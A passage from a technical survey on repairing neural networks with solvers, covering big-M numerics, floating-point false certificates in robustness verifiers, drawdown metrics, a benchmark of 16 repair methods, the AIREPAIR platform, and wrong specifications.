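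A repair program that mixes tiny weights with a huge M could fail in the same way. Gurobi recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude, and solving again with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ when an infeasibility result looks doubtful. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* setting, which is off by default, targets the big-M leak described earlier.

Bounds that are too narrow in big-M constraints do more harm in rechecking a network than in repairing it. A repair found with such bounds still meets the specification, but a verifier that uses them can miss a violation.

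Suppose the output in the worked example must be at least 0.9 for every x from 1 to 1.1. Before the repair, the second unit was off throughout this interval and the output equalled x. In the repaired network the unit is on, and the output at x = 1.1 is 0.86, which violates the requirement. A verifier that still assumes the unit is off will wrongly conclude that the requirement holds, so it has to compute its bounds from the repaired weights.

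### Floating-point arithmetic

Computers normally store numbers in floating point, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation, but most verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this mismatch to find inputs that disproved robustness claims made by a complete verifier.

One might expect a more cautious verifier to absorb such small errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested one that computes a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change. It certifies an image if the top class leads by more than the outputs could change within a given distance of the image. The verifier computes in exact fractions and has been formally proven correct.

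Murray found false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers, but only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 at 32-bit precision, and between about 0.0004 and 0.009 at 16-bit precision. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search for pairs of ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate.

Murray then tampered with the digit classifier, adding a million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 98.33%. The verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. The same change to a classifier of colour photographs made at least 370 of its certificates (7.9%) false.

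The ordinary networks were safe in practice because most images passed the test by a margin much larger than the rounding errors. A minimal repair leaves no such margin at the inputs that determine it, so the repairer has to add one. A repair whose large weights cancel one another could also magnify rounding errors, as Murray's biases did. This is another reason to limit the size of weight changes.

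Murray's method extends the test with a proven limit on rounding error and takes milliseconds per input on fully connected ReLU networks. GPUPoly, part of the ERAN verifier, also accounts for floating-point rounding, but at 32-bit precision it lost most of its certificates on most of the networks tested.

A verifier that reads a network from a file may also miss details of the program that runs it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that common exchange formats hide the program's number types and numerical optimisations. The activation function SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic, but it does decrease in places when a program computes it with 32-bit numbers.

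Running the finished program on the target hardware with every listed input shows conclusively whether a point repair worked, provided the program always gives the same result for the same input. For a region repair, this test usefully supplements the verifier's proof but cannot replace it.

### Drawdown, generalisation and baselines

Average accuracy can hide new errors, so You and colleagues also measure the negative flip rate, the share of test inputs that the network got right before the repair and wrong after it. If a repair corrects the answers to 40 of 1,000 test inputs and breaks the answers to 40 others, accuracy stays the same but the negative flip rate is 4%.

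The repairer needs three separate sets of data: one for the repair, one for choosing settings such as the free layer or the margin, and one for the final measurement. You et al. note that some published evaluations used part of the test data for the repair itself, which makes the results look better than they are.

A repaired network that passes every test can still fail on other inputs. If none of n independent test inputs fails, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.15% for 2,000 inputs. Successive readings from one person's walk are not independent, so the bound from 2,000 of them is weaker.

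The faults used to measure generalisation should come from different sources from the faults in the repair list. Rotated copies of the same photographs are too similar. If a search tool found the original faults, a different tool should supply the test faults.

Fine-tuning is a fair baseline only if it gets the same inputs and extra data as the solver and its learning rate is properly tuned. If the fine-tuned network passes the same verifier, the exact repair no longer has the advantage of a guarantee, and the two have to be compared on drawdown and generalisation. The other baseline is to repair randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, since these did practically as well as ranked ones in QNNRepair's largest test.

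### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

In December 2025, You and colleagues published a comparison that follows most of these rules. They collected 36 repair methods and tested the 16 that were recent enough and that they could reproduce. They used five image classifiers, from an eight-layer network that reads digits to a 249-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The study covers only the repair of wrong predictions, not of hidden triggers or unfairness.

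| What the method changes | Errors corrected | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole network | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| one layer or the architecture | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| selected neurons | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

These are averages over images not used in the repair. Methods that corrected more errors generally introduced more new ones too. A repair corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 combinations of method and network, and in ten of those 11 the repair changed the whole network.

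Results also worsened as networks grew. Apricot, which adjusts a network's weights using copies trained on parts of the data, corrected over 70% of the digit reader's errors but only 2.62% of a ResNet18's. On the 249-layer network, it lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

The side effects varied widely. HUDD, which retrains on representative failures, did relatively well on accuracy but made every network easier to fool with altered images. On a face classifier, 3M-DNN worsened a measure of racial unfairness by 44%, while INNER, which adjusts neurons to restore the features of each class, improved it by 34%.

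Of the three methods that rely on a solver or verifier, REASSURE worked on two of the networks and VeRe on one. 3M-DNN worked on four, but in a less compute-intensive version that repaired only one part of each network. The averages for one-layer methods therefore come from six combinations.

The study lists several other solver-based methods without running them, including Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled repair, APRNN, NNrepair, the method of Goldberger and colleagues, and Majd and colleagues' 2021 method. It therefore offers no evidence on hidden-layer repair by integer programming. Its measurements also don't reflect whether a method guarantees its repair on the listed inputs. The solver-based methods it did run were fast. 3M-DNN took less than a minute per repair, while Apricot took between 14 and 227 hours.

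In a study by You and colleagues, combining the original and repaired networks, for example by averaging their confidence scores, reduced the side effects. But this would undo a provable repair. In the worked example, the original output at x = 2 is 1.1 and the repaired output is 0.5. Their average, 0.8, breaks the specification.

### Comparing repair tools with AIREPAIR

*AIREPAIR* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a platform that runs several repair tools on the same network. The user supplies a trained network in PyTorch or TensorFlow format. The platform converts it, sets up the software each tool needs, runs the tools and measures the network before and after repair.

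Besides accuracy, Song and colleagues report precision and "constraint accuracy", the share of predictions that give certain groups of classes either a very high or very low probability. The five built-in tools (Apricot, DeepRepair, DL2, DeepState and RNNRepair) are all heuristic. Song and colleagues cite solver-based methods but do not include any.

No tool was best in every test. On three classifiers of small colour photographs, DL2 raised constraint accuracy by 5 to 10 points and DeepRepair lowered it by 9 to 13. On a harder set with 100 classes, DeepRepair raised accuracy by 11 to 21 points, but those networks started below 48%, so much of the gain may come from extra training. Some of the figures also look wrong, because DL2's reported gains on the two simplest datasets would put constraint accuracy above 100%.

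AIREPAIR can test a network without repairing it, so a user could compare a solver's repair with those made by the built-in tools. The test would not check whether the repaired network meets its specification, which still needs a verifier.

### The smallest weight change and the smallest change in behaviour

Fu and Li object that a small weight change need not be a small change in behaviour, and the worked example supports them. Its second unit starts with an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −1.1 and an outgoing weight of −1. Doubling the first two and halving the third changes the weights by 2.6 in total but leaves the output the same for every input. The minimal repair changes the weights by 0.6 and lowers the output at x = 3 from 1.1 to 0.1.

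The size of a repair also depends on this arbitrary scale. If the repairer starts from the doubled weights, the same repair has size 1.2.

Weight change is still a rough guide to a repair's side effects, and it can be measured without data. You et al. found that methods that modify a network more extensively tend to break more correct answers.

When data is available, the objective can include the network's error on it, as in the work of Majd and colleagues. If the worked example has only the condition at x = 2, the smallest weight change, 0.3, lowers the output at x = 1 from 1 to 0.8. If the objective also includes the error at x = 1, and penalizes an error of 0.1 more than a weight change of 0.3, the best repair becomes w = 1.5 and b = −1.5, and the output at x = 1 stays at 1.

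But this repair gives an output of 0 at x = 3, where the smaller repair gave 0.2, because the data did not include that input. Adding it would not solve the problem, because that would change only the objective and not the repairs that the free weights allow. Any repair of the second unit that keeps the output at x = 1 at 0.9 or more and lowers the output at x = 2 to 0.5 gives an output of 0.1 or less at x = 3.

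A repairer can also limit the number of broken answers directly. For each example i that the network gets right, let sᵢ be a binary variable and require the correct class to lead every other class by at least m − Msᵢ, where m is a margin and M is a large constant. Setting sᵢ to 1 lifts this requirement for example i, and a cap on the sum of the sᵢ limits how many examples the solver may exempt. The program grows by one binary variable per example.

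The data term resolves the objection only for inputs like those in the data, so a proof of minimality should count for little in the decision to accept a repair.

### When the specification is wrong

An incomplete specification lets bad networks pass, such as one that approves every credit applicant. A wrong specification can be worse, because an exact solver enforces every mistake in it. If a single input is mislabelled, fine-tuning on an average error may not fit the wrong label, but the solver has to make the network output it.

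A few checks before the repair can catch such mistakes. If trusted records of correct behaviour violate a requirement, either the records or the requirement must be wrong. Solving with and without a suspect requirement shows how much of the weight change that requirement causes. In the worked example, adding the condition at x = 1 raises the smallest repair from 0.3 to 0.6.

If the program is infeasible, Gurobi can compute an irreducible inconsistent subsystem, a set of constraints that conflict but would have a solution if any one of them were removed. Someone can then review a few requirements instead of a long list. The fix may be to free another weight rather than change a requirement. In the counterexample-guided example, the second unit could satisfy any two of the three conditions, but satisfying all three required freeing another weight.

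The objection also applies to fine-tuning and ordinary testing, since the labels in a dataset are a specification too and can be wrong. It is more serious when the requirement is hard for people to check. An engineer can judge whether an ankle angle should stay between −14° and 24°, but nobody can look at every image in a box around a photograph to confirm that the label still fits.

If a requirement is found to be wrong after deployment, the repairer should correct it and start again from the original weights, because a second repair that starts from the repaired weights will stay as close as it can to values chosen to satisfy the wrong requirement.
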